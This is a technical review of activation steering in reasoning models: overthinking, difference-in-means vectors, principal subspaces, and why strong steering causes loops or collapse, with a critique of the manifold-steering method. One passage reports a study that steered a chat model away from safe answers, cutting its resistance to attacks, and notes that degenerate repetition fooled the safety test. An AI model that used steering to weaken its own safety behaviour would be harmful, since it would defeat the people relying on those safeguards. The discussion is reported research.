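# Off-manifold interference when steering reasoning models, and projecting steering vectors onto the activation manifold

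## Steering vectors, reasoning models and the activation manifold

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, while it generates text, without changing its weights. To make a model refuse more or hedge less, a researcher finds a direction in activation space associated with that behaviour, then pushes the activations along that direction or removes it from them. This takes little compute and often works, but strong steering can damage the text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists this as a limitation, along with the uneven effect of steering across inputs.

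Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, found the same problem in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They steered these models towards shorter reasoning, but beyond a certain steering strength the reasoning stopped getting shorter and then grew longer again. They attributed this to the part of the steering vector that lies outside the few directions in which activations ordinarily vary, and called its unwanted effect interference. Their method, manifold steering, projects the vector onto those directions before applying it.

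### Reasoning models and overthinking

Given a question x, a reasoning model writes a series of reasoning steps c₁, …, cₜ followed by a final answer y, in the notation of *Don't Overthink It*, a survey by Yue, Du and colleagues (2025). In DeepSeek-R1, an openly released model that set the pattern for many others, a pair of markers encloses the reasoning, and the text between them is called the think block. It reads like someone thinking aloud, with "wait" or "alternatively" where the model backtracks. Much steering research uses distilled models, which are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to reproduce R1's reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, against 14.4 for the ordinary models,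 and used a larger share of them to backtrack or express uncertainty.

Some of that extra text is useful. The rest is overthinking, which consists of redundant checks and restarts that do not improve the answer. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3. It had the right answer after 39 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but continued to 901 tokens and reached the answer twelve more times, checking it by subtraction and redoing the sum in binary and in Roman numerals.

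How common this is depends on how one defines it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts every token after the first step at which the model's provisional answer matches its final one, which gives 41–52% of reasoning tokens across five models. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought at many points, had the model answer 16 times from each cut, and looked for the earliest cut with the best accuracy. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after that point. The figure was 82.4% for R1-7B, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, on the competition problems of MATH500. Huang and colleagues run much of their analysis on this same model and benchmark.

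The redundant reasoning reduced accuracy only slightly, though. On the same pairing, accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 2.82 percentage points below accuracy at the best cut, and the true loss is probably smaller, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. In principle, much of the reasoning could be trimmed with little loss of accuracy, but the best cut can only be identified in hindsight.

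### The residual stream and steering vectors

The transformer, the architecture behind all these models, keeps one running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token, a vector that stands for the token alone, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at one position. Writing h⁽ˡ⁾ for the stream after layer l, and a⁽ˡ⁾ and m⁽ˡ⁾ for what the two parts add,

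h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾.

The stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Its dimension d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector inserted at one layer stays there for every later layer to read, unless some layer cancels it. The equation omits a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues mostly fold this step into the weights, which is reasonable for their purpose, but the step matters more when steering is very strong. If the inserted vector is much longer than the rest of the stream, rescaling the sum shrinks the rest.

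The usual recipe for a steering vector is difference-in-means. Take a set of examples D₊ that show the behaviour and a contrasting set D₋, record the activation h(x) at the same layer for each example, and subtract the averages:

v = (1/|D₊|) Σ h(x) over D₊ − (1/|D₋|) Σ h(x) over D₋.

For overthinking, D₊ contains examples of redundant reasoning and D₋ contains examples of concise reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues look for narrower behaviours, such as backtracking, and use the whole dataset as D₋. The formula doesn't isolate the behaviour of interest, so if the examples in D₊ are also longer, harder or about different topics, v includes those differences too. It also includes sampling error.

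There are two common ways to apply the result. Additive steering adds a multiple of the vector,

h' = h + αv,

with a negative α to weaken the behaviour. Directional ablation first rescales v to a unit vector r = v/‖v‖. The number rᵀh is then the amount of h that points along r, and ablation subtracts a multiple of that amount:

h' = h − α r(rᵀh).

Both formulas have a steering strength α, but in ablation it scales each activation's own component along r, while in addition it scales a fixed vector. Suppose r = (1, 0), and two tokens have activations (6, 2) and (1, 2). Ablation with α = 1 subtracts 6 from the first coordinate of one and 1 from that of the other, so both become (0, 2). Addition with v = −r can't produce this result with a single α. At α = 1 the activations become (5, 2) and (0, 2), so only the second loses its whole component along r. At α = 6 the first becomes (0, 2), but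 the second overshoots to (−5, 2).

Ablation with strength α multiplies the component along r by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 therefore removes the component for every token, α = 2 reverses its sign without changing the length of h, and anything above 2 makes the activation longer. In additive steering, the effect of a given α depends on how the experimenter scaled v, so it is a mistake to compare strengths across papers by α alone. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses a vector of length 1, so α is the distance the activation moves. Venhoff and colleagues scale the vector to the average activation length, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) makes the added vector proportional to the length of each token's own activation.

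Huang and colleagues apply ablation at every layer and token position, so its effects can accumulate. If no layer wrote anything new along r, α = 0.3 would leave 70% of the component after one layer and about 3% after ten. This is an extreme case, since real layers do write along r again, but it shows that a strength below 1 may still end up removing nearly all of the component.

There is fairly good evidence that steering can control reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues tested a backtracking vector in distilled R1 models on 50 unseen tasks. The models backtracked more often when the vector was added and less often when it was subtracted. The same pattern held for voicing uncertainty and testing examples. Results like these show that the direction has an effect, but not that the model itself uses the direction to produce the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability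 research, rightly treats the second claim as much stronger.

### Principal components and projection

Activations do not spread evenly over their d dimensions, and principal component analysis (PCA) measures how unevenly. Collect N activations h₁, …, h_N from one layer, compute their mean μ, and form the covariance matrix

C = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of C are perpendicular directions called the principal components, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the sample along uᵢ. With the eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, the explained variance of the top k components is their share of the total variance, (λ₁ + … + λₖ)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d). Huang and colleagues find that ten components explain over 70% of the variance in R1-7B, whose activation space has several thousand dimensions.

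Such findings support the idea of an activation manifold, a low-dimensional set near which the activations on ordinary inputs are supposed to lie. The simplest estimate of this manifold is the principal subspace, the span of the top k principal components. This estimate is flat, although "manifold" usually suggests something curved. It is also incomplete, since up to 30% of the variance in this case lies outside it, spread thinly over thousands of directions.

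To project onto the principal subspace, put the top k components side by side as the columns of a matrix U and let P = UUᵀ. Applied to a vector, Uᵀ reads off its k coordinates in the subspace and U rebuilds a vector from those coordinates alone. Any steering direction then splits in two:

r = Pr + (I − P)r.

Pr lies inside the subspace. The other term, (I − P)r, is the discarded component. The two are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of r. For example, if the subspace is the plane of the first two axes in three dimensions and r = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the kept part is (0.6, 0, 0) and the discarded component is (0, 0, 0.8), so only 36% of the squared length survives. Rescaled to length 1, the kept part becomes (1, 0, 0), which is at an angle of 53 degrees to r. Projection has replaced r with a rather different vector. If r were (0.99, 0, 0.14), the change would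 be slight. One has to measure how much of a real steering vector survives.

The algebra works for any k perpendicular unit vectors, and they need not be chosen by variance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, for instance, looks for directions in which activations are large for the target behaviour and close to zero for competing behaviours.

### Three meanings of "off-manifold"

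Researchers often explain bad steering results by calling the steered activation "off-manifold". They mean at least three different things by it.

In the flat sense, an activation h is off-manifold if it lies outside the principal subspace shifted to pass through the mean μ. Its distance from the shifted subspace is ‖(I − P)(h − μ)‖, where P is the orthogonal projection onto the principal subspace. Adding a vector that lies in the principal subspace doesn't change this distance at any steering strength.

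In the covariance sense, an activation is further off the manifold the less probable it is given the spread of the data. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, √((h − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)), which expresses distance in standard deviations. If the variance is 100 along one axis and 1 along another, a shift of 5 is half a standard deviation along the first and five along the second. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) computes this distance after reducing the activations with PCA, and classes an activation as out of distribution when its distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the distances in the data. This test detects a large enough push within the principal subspace but misses a push orthogonal to it, because PCA removes the orthogonal component before the distance is computed.

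In the curved sense, the manifold is a bent surface or a loop, and an activation is off the manifold when it leaves that surface or loop. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fit a ring through a model's average activations for the seven days of the week and note that a straight line from one day to another cuts through the middle. (Their method is also called "manifold steering", but it moves along the curve and is different from the method of Huang and colleagues.) *Curveball Steering* (2026) found in experiments on synthetic data that straight pushes ended up further from a curved surface as their strength increased. Researchers can disagree about the manifold's shape. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the ring, but also draws a closed curve through seven weekday averages. In any such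 construction, the data determine only seven points, and the rest of the shape depends on which curve is chosen.

A circle is enough to show how the three senses differ. Suppose the activations in a three-dimensional space lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane of the first two axes. Two principal components explain all of the variance, and the principal subspace is that plane. Steering from (1, 0, 0) with v = (−2, 0, 0) at α = 1 leads to the opposite point of the circle, (−1, 0, 0).

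| Activation | How it arises | Distance from the plane | Mahalanobis distance within the plane | Distance from the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | unsteered | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−5, 0, 0) | α = 3 | 0 | 7.1 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | a push out of the plane | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The centre of the circle lies in the plane, so it is on-manifold in the flat sense. It is also the most typical point by covariance, because it is the mean. But no activation in the data is near it, so it is off-manifold in the curved sense. The two senses can also disagree in the other direction. If we keep one principal component instead of two, the flat estimate shrinks to a line through the centre. Most of the circle is then off-manifold in the flat sense, although every point on it is real data.

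*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) uses an even stricter definition, under which a steered activation is off-manifold if no prompt would produce it exactly. It proves that steering with a random vector produces such an activation with probability one. The theorem doesn't help distinguish good steering from bad, because it applies to gentle, successful steering as well as to steering that does severe damage.

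Manifold steering treats the low-dimensional manifold as a linear subspace, which Huang and colleagues estimate with PCA and project onto with P = UUᵀ. This keeps the intervention from pushing activations out of the principal subspace of the layer where they estimated it. It does not limit how far activations move within that subspace or prevent them from cutting across a curve that lies inside it.

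## What happens as steering strength rises

Huang and colleagues first tested steering without projection. They ablated the difference-in-means direction for overthinking from R1-7B while the model solved problems from MATH500. These problems had not been used to compute the direction. They then repeated the test with increasing values of α.

Without steering, R1-7B averaged 3,824 tokens per response on MATH500 and solved 88.2% of the problems. As the steering strength α rose, the average response got shorter and then levelled off. Beyond α = 1.5 it grew again until it was almost as long as without steering.

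Huang and colleagues also give an example of collapse, in which the steered model was asked what power of 4 equals 8 (the answer is 3/2) and wrote a 1 followed by a long string of zeros. They attribute both this response and the rebound to interference, but they don't give the α used in the example or the share of responses that collapsed at any strength. Without that share, it is unclear whether the rebound came from a few endless responses or from responses getting longer in general.

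### How a few loops can raise the average

In these experiments the model stops at 16,384 tokens whether or not it has answered, so a response stuck in a loop counts as 16,384 tokens. If a share p of the responses loops to this cap and the others average m tokens, the overall average is

(1 − p)m + 16,384p.

As a hypothetical example, suppose steering works well on 85% of problems, with an average of 1,500 tokens, and sends the other 15% into loops that run to 16,384 tokens. The average is then 0.85 × 1,500 + 0.15 × 16,384, or about 3,730 tokens, which is close to the unsteered average of 3,824. The average can therefore return to its starting point while most responses stay far shorter than before. Each further percentage point of looping would add about 149 tokens to the average.

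The formula also limits how common such loops can have been. If the sweep used the same cap as the main experiments, an average of 3,824 means that at most 23% of R1-7B's responses reached it, even if all the others were empty. So more than three quarters ended on their own even where the rebound was nearly complete, though some of these may have been garbled too.

The rebound might not involve loops. Longer but coherent reasoning would also raise the average, and this is plausible because ablation with α above 1 reverses the component along the direction.

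In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case of broken text causing a rebound, in a model that does not write long chains of thought. They steered the chat model Gemma-2-9b-it towards and away from safe answers. Without steering, the model resisted 70.4% of the attacks in a test set. Steering it away from safety lowered this to as little as 16.6%, but the rate jumped to 100% once the multiplier went below −8, because the model was repeating harmless tokens and the safety test counted this as a successful defence. A fluency score based on short word sequences fell from 5.4 without steering to below 3. Strong steering towards safety also produced a perfect defence rate and a sharp drop in fluency.

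Wang and colleagues could rule out that very strong steering reverses its own effect, as the defence rate alone might have suggested, because they also measured fluency. Huang and colleagues report no comparable score for their sweep, so their rebound may or may not be a real reversal.

### Less accurate without collapsing

Steering can also do harm when its intended effect is too strong. If a model stops reasoning before it has solved the problem, its answers get worse even though its text remains coherent.

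The most detailed strength curves come from Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. They recorded activations at the marker that opens the think block, before the model had written any reasoning. A linear model could predict the number of reasoning tokens from these activations alone, with a correlation above 0.8 between predicted and actual lengths. To get a steering vector, they averaged the activations for each of the five difficulty levels in the MATH dataset and subtracted the easiest level's average from each of the others. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and got longer with difficulty. Sheng and colleagues averaged them and added λ times the result at every layer and token position, with λ between −0.2 and 0.2. Setting λ to −0.2 subtracts a fifth of the average difference between harder questions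 and the easiest ones.

On MATH500, negative λ shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. Positive λ lengthened it and sometimes helped a little. The results on code execution, where the model works out what a program outputs, show the cost of each cut:

| λ | R1-14B tokens | R1-14B accuracy | R1-7B tokens | R1-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,428 | 91.0% | 1,626 | 79.2% |
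| −0.05 | 1,267 | 91.5% | 1,210 | 79.3% |
| −0.1 | 930 | 82.1% | 678 | 72.7% |
| −0.15 | 461 | 74.0% | 358 | 66.8% |
| −0.2 | 347 | 68.4% | 281 | 61.9% |

The first cut did not lower accuracy, as expected if it removed only redundant reasoning. After that, accuracy fell with every further cut. Loops in the reasoning can't account for much of this. R1-14B's responses averaged 347 tokens, so at most 2% of them could have reached the 16,384-token cap, but its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points.

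Sheng and colleagues did not measure repetition, so some of the short responses may have been garbled, but too little thinking is the more likely explanation. Negative λ raised the model's score for the marker that closes the think block far more than the scores of randomly chosen tokens, directly making the model more likely to stop thinking early. In one example, R1-32B had to calculate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. Without steering, it solved the problem several times in 2,253 tokens. With steering, it grouped the numbers into 50 pairs, each worth −1, and gave the right answer in a few ordinary sentences.

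Huang and colleagues' projected direction can produce the same loss. When they took it from layer 25 of R1-7B instead of layer 27, the average response length on MATH500 dropped to 1,070 tokens and accuracy dropped to 72.2%. At most 6.5% of those responses can have reached the token cap, so most of the 16-point loss in accuracy must have come from responses that ended before reaching it.

The best stopping point differs from problem to problem, but a fixed steering strength pushes the model to stop earlier on all of them, including those that need more reasoning. The large redundant share that Guan and colleagues found in R1-7B's reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily allow much deeper cuts than these.

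The results for R1-8B, which is built on Llama instead of Qwen, don't fit this account. The model was so sensitive to steering that Sheng and colleagues used strengths ten times smaller. At λ = −0.02, its reasoning on MATH500 was only 12% shorter, but accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.2%. On the harder problems of OlympiadBench, a 4% cut in length came with a 6-point loss in accuracy. Such small cuts seem unlikely to explain such large losses. Perhaps some responses became much shorter while others looped, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Or perhaps the steering damaged the reasoning without shortening it much. The averages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

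The smallest model, R1-1.5B, did worse when it wrote more. Its accuracy on code execution was 8.7% without steering, 26.3% at λ = −0.2 and 0.8% at λ = 0.2, where its responses averaged 10,482 tokens. Sheng and colleagues found that in its long responses the model tended to lose track of the instructions and sometimes reached the length cap before answering.

Wang and colleagues also tested length control, with a much simpler vector. They wrote one long and one short chain of thought for the question "1 + 1 =" and took the difference between their activations. Depending on the sign and size of the multiplier, the vector lengthened or shortened R1-7B's reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They report that accuracy held. The success of such a crude vector suggests that a direction controlling length is fairly easy to find. The result is weaker evidence about the harm from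 strong steering, because GSM8K problems are easy and the model can solve them with much less reasoning than it normally uses.

Neither of these experiments on reasoning length produced a rebound like the one at α = 1.5, but this doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues. Adding a fifth of a vector is a different intervention from ablating a direction at every layer with α = 1.5, and a wider range of λ might also have caused collapse.

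### Loops that arise without steering

Reasoning models also get stuck in loops without steering. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 700 problems that tend to cause this, such as calculating square roots to many decimal places, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes. R1-7B looped on 62% of them. On ordinary benchmarks, it looped on 6.7% of the AIME 2025 competition problems and 7.5% of a sample of graduate-level questions.

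Numerical loops, in which the model repeats digits, are common in all kinds of language models. Statement loops, in which it repeats sentences, mostly affect reasoning models. They made up 45 of R1-7B's 62 percentage points, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, had a statement-loop rate below 1%.

Steering is a more likely cause of the string of zeros in Huang and colleagues' example than the calculation itself. The zeros look like a numerical loop, but Duan and colleagues trace such loops mainly to calculations that require long expansions with repeating digits, and finding the power of 4 that equals 8 doesn't require one. Confirming that steering is the cause would require running the same problem many times without it to see whether the zeros ever appear.

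Statement loops develop more gradually. In R1-14B they often began when the model could not solve a problem but kept trying. Words such as "but" and "wait" became more frequent, and the model rephrased the same ideas before it started repeating itself verbatim. The repetition then sustained itself, because the model attends most to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens were repetitive, further repetition became still more likely. If steered models behave the same way, steering would only have to start a loop, and the finished text might look the same as text from a loop that started without steering.

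Spontaneous loops also complicate the evidence that steering works. To find examples of overthinking, Huang and colleagues looked for questions on which all five of a model's responses ran past 16,000 tokens without finishing and contained more than 20 hesitation words each. Some of these responses may well have been statement loops. If so, the direction they computed could partly reflect being stuck in a loop, and moderate steering along it could shorten the average response by preventing loops. If 5% of unsteered responses on MATH500 hit the cap, for example, bringing only those down to the length of the others would cut the overall average by 17%.

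The number of loops at a given strength is hard to interpret without an unsteered baseline on the same problems. Even with a baseline, comparing totals could be misleading, because steering may prevent loops on some problems and cause them on others. Detecting this would require comparing the responses problem by problem, with several samples for each.

The count also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Duan and colleagues found that raising the temperature reduced looping, but numerical loops persisted even at a temperature of 1. Huang and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues both sampled at 0.6.

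### Telling too little thinking from broken text

The usual measures respond differently to a response that stops too soon, one that loops and one that is incoherent without repeating itself:

| Measure | Stops too soon | Loops to the cap | Incoherent without repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | falls | rises | may rise or fall |
| Cap rate | does not rise | rises | may rise |
| Repetition score | normal | high | normal |
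| Perplexity | normal | usually low | high |
| Accuracy | falls | falls | falls |

The cap rate is the share of responses that reach the token limit. It is the easiest of these measures to report, and it would show whether endless responses can explain a rebound. It doesn't distinguish a loop from a long but coherent attempt at a hard problem, so it works best with a repetition score.

A simple repetition score is the share of n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, that are not new:

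1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (total number of n-grams).

For example, a 1,000-token passage that repeats one 20-token sentence contains 997 four-token runs, only 20 of them distinct, so it scores 0.98. Ordinary reasoning also reuses phrases and numbers, and the score tends to rise with length, so a fair comparison uses unsteered text of about the same length. Some repetition is correct, as in a long decimal expansion. Duan and colleagues limited their arithmetic problems to 500 digits so that they could tell a legitimate calculation from an endless one.

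Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Incoherent text has a high perplexity. A loop usually has a low one, because each repetition is easy to predict from the last. When R1-14B entered a loop, Duan and colleagues saw the uncertainty of its predictions fall towards zero. By perplexity alone, such a response could pass for unusually fluent.

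Another reason not to rely on the steered model's own probabilities is that its predictions can be very uncertain when its output becomes repetitive. When Wang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9b-it at a multiplier of −8, about the strength where its output became repetitive, its five most likely next tokens each had a probability below 0.08. R1-14B's predictions were much more confident in its spontaneous loops, although the two models are too different for a close comparison. Computing perplexity with the unsteered model is safer because it at least keeps the standard the same at every strength.

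Accuracy falls in all three cases, so it is informative only when wrong answers are counted separately from missing ones. For example, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, Sheng and colleagues found that R1-7B's accuracy fell from 33.9% to 5.7% at λ = −0.2. A model that merely thought too little should still score about 25% by guessing, so many of these responses probably contained no valid answer. The average length was 1,022 tokens, so at most 6% of responses can have reached the cap. Any other missing answers must have had a different cause, perhaps the wrong answer format.

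Measuring length can be misleading if it counts only the think block. Sheng and colleagues tried to shorten R1-7B's reasoning without steering, by doubling the model's score for the think block's closing marker at every step. On MATH500, the reasoning fell from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the text after the marker grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, and accuracy dropped from 92.2% to 56.2%. The complete responses were 80% longer, even though the reasoning was 70% shorter.

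## The case that harm comes from outside the principal subspace

Huang and colleagues trace the rebound at high steering strength to the way they obtained the steering direction. Activations vary mostly along a few directions. Overthinking is a difference between two groups of activations, so they expect its true direction to lie among those few. A difference-in-means vector, however, can have a component along any of the thousands of dimensions in the activation space, and most of these have nothing to do with overthinking. They therefore write the direction as

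r = r_overthinking + r_other,

where r_overthinking lies in the principal subspace and r_other is the discarded component. Ablating r changes the activation along both parts. On this account, strong ablation pushes the activation so far along r_other that it disrupts unrelated abilities, such as producing normal text.

The way models are trained gives a reason to expect harm from outside the principal subspace. During training, later layers only receive activations that earlier layers produce from real text. If those activations hardly vary along some direction, training does little to shape how later layers respond to a large value along it. But a moderate shift inside the principal subspace resembles the differences between ordinary inputs, which later layers have learned to handle.

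Sampling error is one source of irrelevant components in the vector. Huang and colleagues computed the direction from 100 examples per set, after filtering out outliers. An average over so few examples is slightly wrong in every dimension, and the errors add up. If the direction has length 1, an error of 0.01 along each of 3,600 perpendicular axes has a combined length of 0.6. Their Theorem 4.1 gives a formula for the expected size of this error outside the principal subspace. They call the error significant but don't report the length of r_other for any of their models.

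### How few dimensions the activations occupy

The main evidence that activations lie near a low-dimensional subspace is that ten principal components explain over 70% of their variance in R1-7B. If the variance were the same in every direction, the top ten components of a sample this size would explain only a few per cent.

It is less clear that the direction for overthinking lies in the span of those ten components. Huang and colleagues call this a reasonable assumption, but how reasonable it is depends on which activations went into the PCA. In the text, they describe a pooled sample of 500 redundant and 500 concise examples, but the caption of their variance plot mentions only the redundant ones.

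A pooled sample would help their case. With two sets of equal size, its covariance is approximately

C ≈ C_within + ¼ δδᵀ,

where C_within is the average covariance inside the sets and δ is the difference between their means. A large difference between the sets therefore shows up as variance. If the means are 6 units apart and the variance inside each set along that line is 1, the pooled variance along the line is 10, and nine tenths of it comes from the difference between the sets. Such a line would probably be close to one of the top components. The two sets do separate clearly in the middle and late layers of R1-7B, so this may well be what happens. PCA on the redundant examples alone would offer no such assurance, because the ways in which redundant examples differ from each other need not include the way in which they differ from concise ones.

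The sample is also narrow. Huang and colleagues cut each redundant response off at the hesitation word "wait" and recorded the activation there. For each concise example, they used only the prompt and recorded the activation just before the reasoning began. The principal components therefore describe activations at only two kinds of position. Steering acts on every token, including digits, equations and final answers, and the activations at those tokens may vary along other directions. The 70% figure is good evidence that activations at the sampled positions are concentrated in a few dimensions, but much weaker evidence that the same is true in the rest of the response.

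### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose the activation space has three dimensions, the mean activation is at the origin, and the principal subspace is the plane of the first two axes. The first axis represents overthinking, and the third represents something unrelated. The estimated steering direction is r = (0.8, 0, 0.6), which has length 1, and one token has the activation h = (10, 5, 1).

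The component of h along r is 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 8.6. Ablation with α = 1 subtracts 8.6 times r, which is (6.88, 0, 5.16), and leaves (3.12, 5, −4.16). Almost a third of the overthinking component remains, while the value on the unrelated axis has moved from 1 to −4.16.

Projecting r onto the plane gives (0.8, 0, 0), and rescaling this to length 1 gives (1, 0, 0). Ablating along this new direction removes the whole overthinking component and leaves the third coordinate unchanged, giving (0, 5, 1).

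A fairer comparison matches the intended effect. To remove the whole overthinking component without projection, α would have to rise to about 1.45:

| Direction | α | Resulting activation | Overthinking left | Distance from the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | (10, 5, 1) | 10 | 1 |
| r | 1 | (3.12, 5, −4.16) | 3.12 | 4.16 |
| r | 1.45 | (0, 5, −6.5) | 0 | 6.5 |
| projected r | 1 | (0, 5, 1) | 0 | 1 |

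Each unit that the unprojected direction removes from the first axis comes with a shift of 0.75 units on the third.

The example also suggests a reason for the plateau before the rebound. After ablation with α = 1, the activation has no component left along r. Ablating r again at the next layer changes nothing unless that layer has added a new component along r, even though 3.12 units of overthinking remain.

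In their Equation 4, Huang and colleagues describe the ablation as the sum of two separate effects:

h' = h − α[(r_overthinkingᵀh) r_overthinking + (r_otherᵀh) r_other].

They call the second term the interference component. In the example, r_otherᵀh is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and multiplying by r_other gives a shift of 0.36 on the third axis, but the actual shift is 5.16. The missing 4.8 comes from a cross-term, (r_overthinkingᵀh) r_other, which is 8 × 0.6 on that axis. A second cross-term, (r_otherᵀh) r_overthinking, accounts for 0.48 of the shift on the first axis. Equation 4 omits both cross-terms, but the proof of Theorem 4.2 in the paper's appendix includes them.

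The cross-term makes the case for interference much stronger. With it, an activation that lies exactly in the plane, such as (10, 5, 0), moves 4.8 units out of the plane, because its large overthinking component determines how much of r_other the ablation subtracts. The disturbance would also tend to be largest at tokens with the most overthinking, which are the ones that steering is supposed to change. Equation 4, which omits the cross-term, predicts no interference for this activation, and less harm from r_other the closer activations lie to the plane.

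Real activations have a nonzero mean, and ablation acts on the mean as well as on the variation around it. If the mean has a large component along r_other, the direct term could be much larger than 0.36. The example also assumes that the third axis is unrelated to overthinking. If they were related, projection would remove part of the intended effect.

### How a shift could grow from layer to layer

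Theorem 4.2 describes what happens to the disturbance after the ablation. Its first part gives the average shift at the layer where the ablation takes place. Let s be the average of rᵀh over the inputs. The average shift is −αs r, and its part outside the subspace has length α|s|‖r_other‖. For the single activation in the example, this length is 1 × 8.6 × 0.6 = 5.16.

Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the length of the whole shift is proportional to α‖r_other‖. This requires r_other to make up nearly all of r. Since r has length 1, the whole shift has length α|s| however r divides between the two parts. The interference argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because the harm is supposed to come from the part of the shift outside the subspace.

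The second part of the theorem gives a lower bound on the shift at the next layer:

‖Δμ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾‖ ≥ γ‖Δμ⁽ˡ⁾‖ + α γ_attn γ_σ σ_min(W) |r_otherᵀh| ‖r_other‖.

Here Δμ⁽ˡ⁾ is the average shift at layer l, and γ is the factor by which the next layer amplifies it. The last term is a further contribution from r_other, where γ_attn and γ_σ are the smallest factors by which attention and the MLP's nonlinear function can scale a change, and σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which the layer's weights can scale it.

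If γ is above 1, the shift compounds. Over 27 layers, a γ of 1.1 would make the shift 13 times as large, although a γ of 1.01 would add only about 31%. Huang and colleagues assume that γ exceeds 1 without deriving or measuring its value, so the growth from layer to layer is a premise of the theorem.

The proof has other assumptions that may fail in a real transformer:

- γ_attn and γ_σ are positive. But attention turns its scores into weights with a function called softmax, which ignores any constant added to all the scores, so some changes disappear completely. The nonlinear function in the proof, GeLU, has a point where its slope is zero.
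- σ_min(W) is above zero, which means that the weights never cancel a change in any direction.
- A first-order approximation is accurate. This works best for small shifts, whereas the harm appears when steering is strong.
- Each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it.

The last term of the bound also omits the cross-term. In the example, |r_otherᵀh| ‖r_other‖ is 0.36, the same small value as in Equation 4, so the theorem understates the disturbance described in its proof.

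A more modest version of the argument relies only on the residual stream, where a shift can persist without amplification. Later layers might add to the shift or partly undo it, and if the norm of the rest of the stream grows with depth, normalisation reduces the effect of a constant shift. One could measure how the shift changes by ablating r at a single layer while the model reads a fixed text, then comparing the activations at each later layer with those from an unsteered run.

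In the theorem, γ multiplies the whole shift, including the part inside the principal subspace, so even a γ well above 1 wouldn't explain why the discarded component in particular does harm. The reason to expect more harm from outside the subspace is still that the later layers have had little training on activations there.

### Support from ordinary chat models

Two studies by other researchers connect the harm from strong steering to the activation manifold, but neither tested a reasoning model. The more detailed one is by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*. They assume that activations lie on or near a low-dimensional set whenever the model handles an input reliably. They also assume that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from this set. For additive steering with strength m, they model the average reliability as

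D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊)^(−p₊) for m ≥ 0,

with separate constants for negative m. The constant m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L₊ sets how far it can move from there before decoding suffers, and p₊ sets how steeply reliability then falls. With m₊ = 0, L₊ = 4 and p₊ = 1, for example, reliability is 0.8 at m = 1, 0.5 at m = 2 and 0.1 at m = 6.

Xu and colleagues used this formula to predict two quantities. For each question they had a pair of prewritten answers, one showing the target trait and one showing its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probabilities for the two answers. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability, log(P/(1 − P)), and is meant to capture whether the model can still produce a valid answer at all. The predictions are

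preference = (am + b)D(m) + c,
utility = b'D(m) + c',

with different constants in D for each.

Utility falls as D falls. Preference first rises in proportion to m, because D is close to 1, and then falls once the loss of reliability outweighs the increase in m. With the constants above, a = 1 and b = c = 0, preference is 0.8 at m = 1, 1.0 at m = 2 and 0.6 at m = 6. This kind of formula can therefore produce an intended effect that peaks and then fades, much as the shortening effect did in R1-7B.

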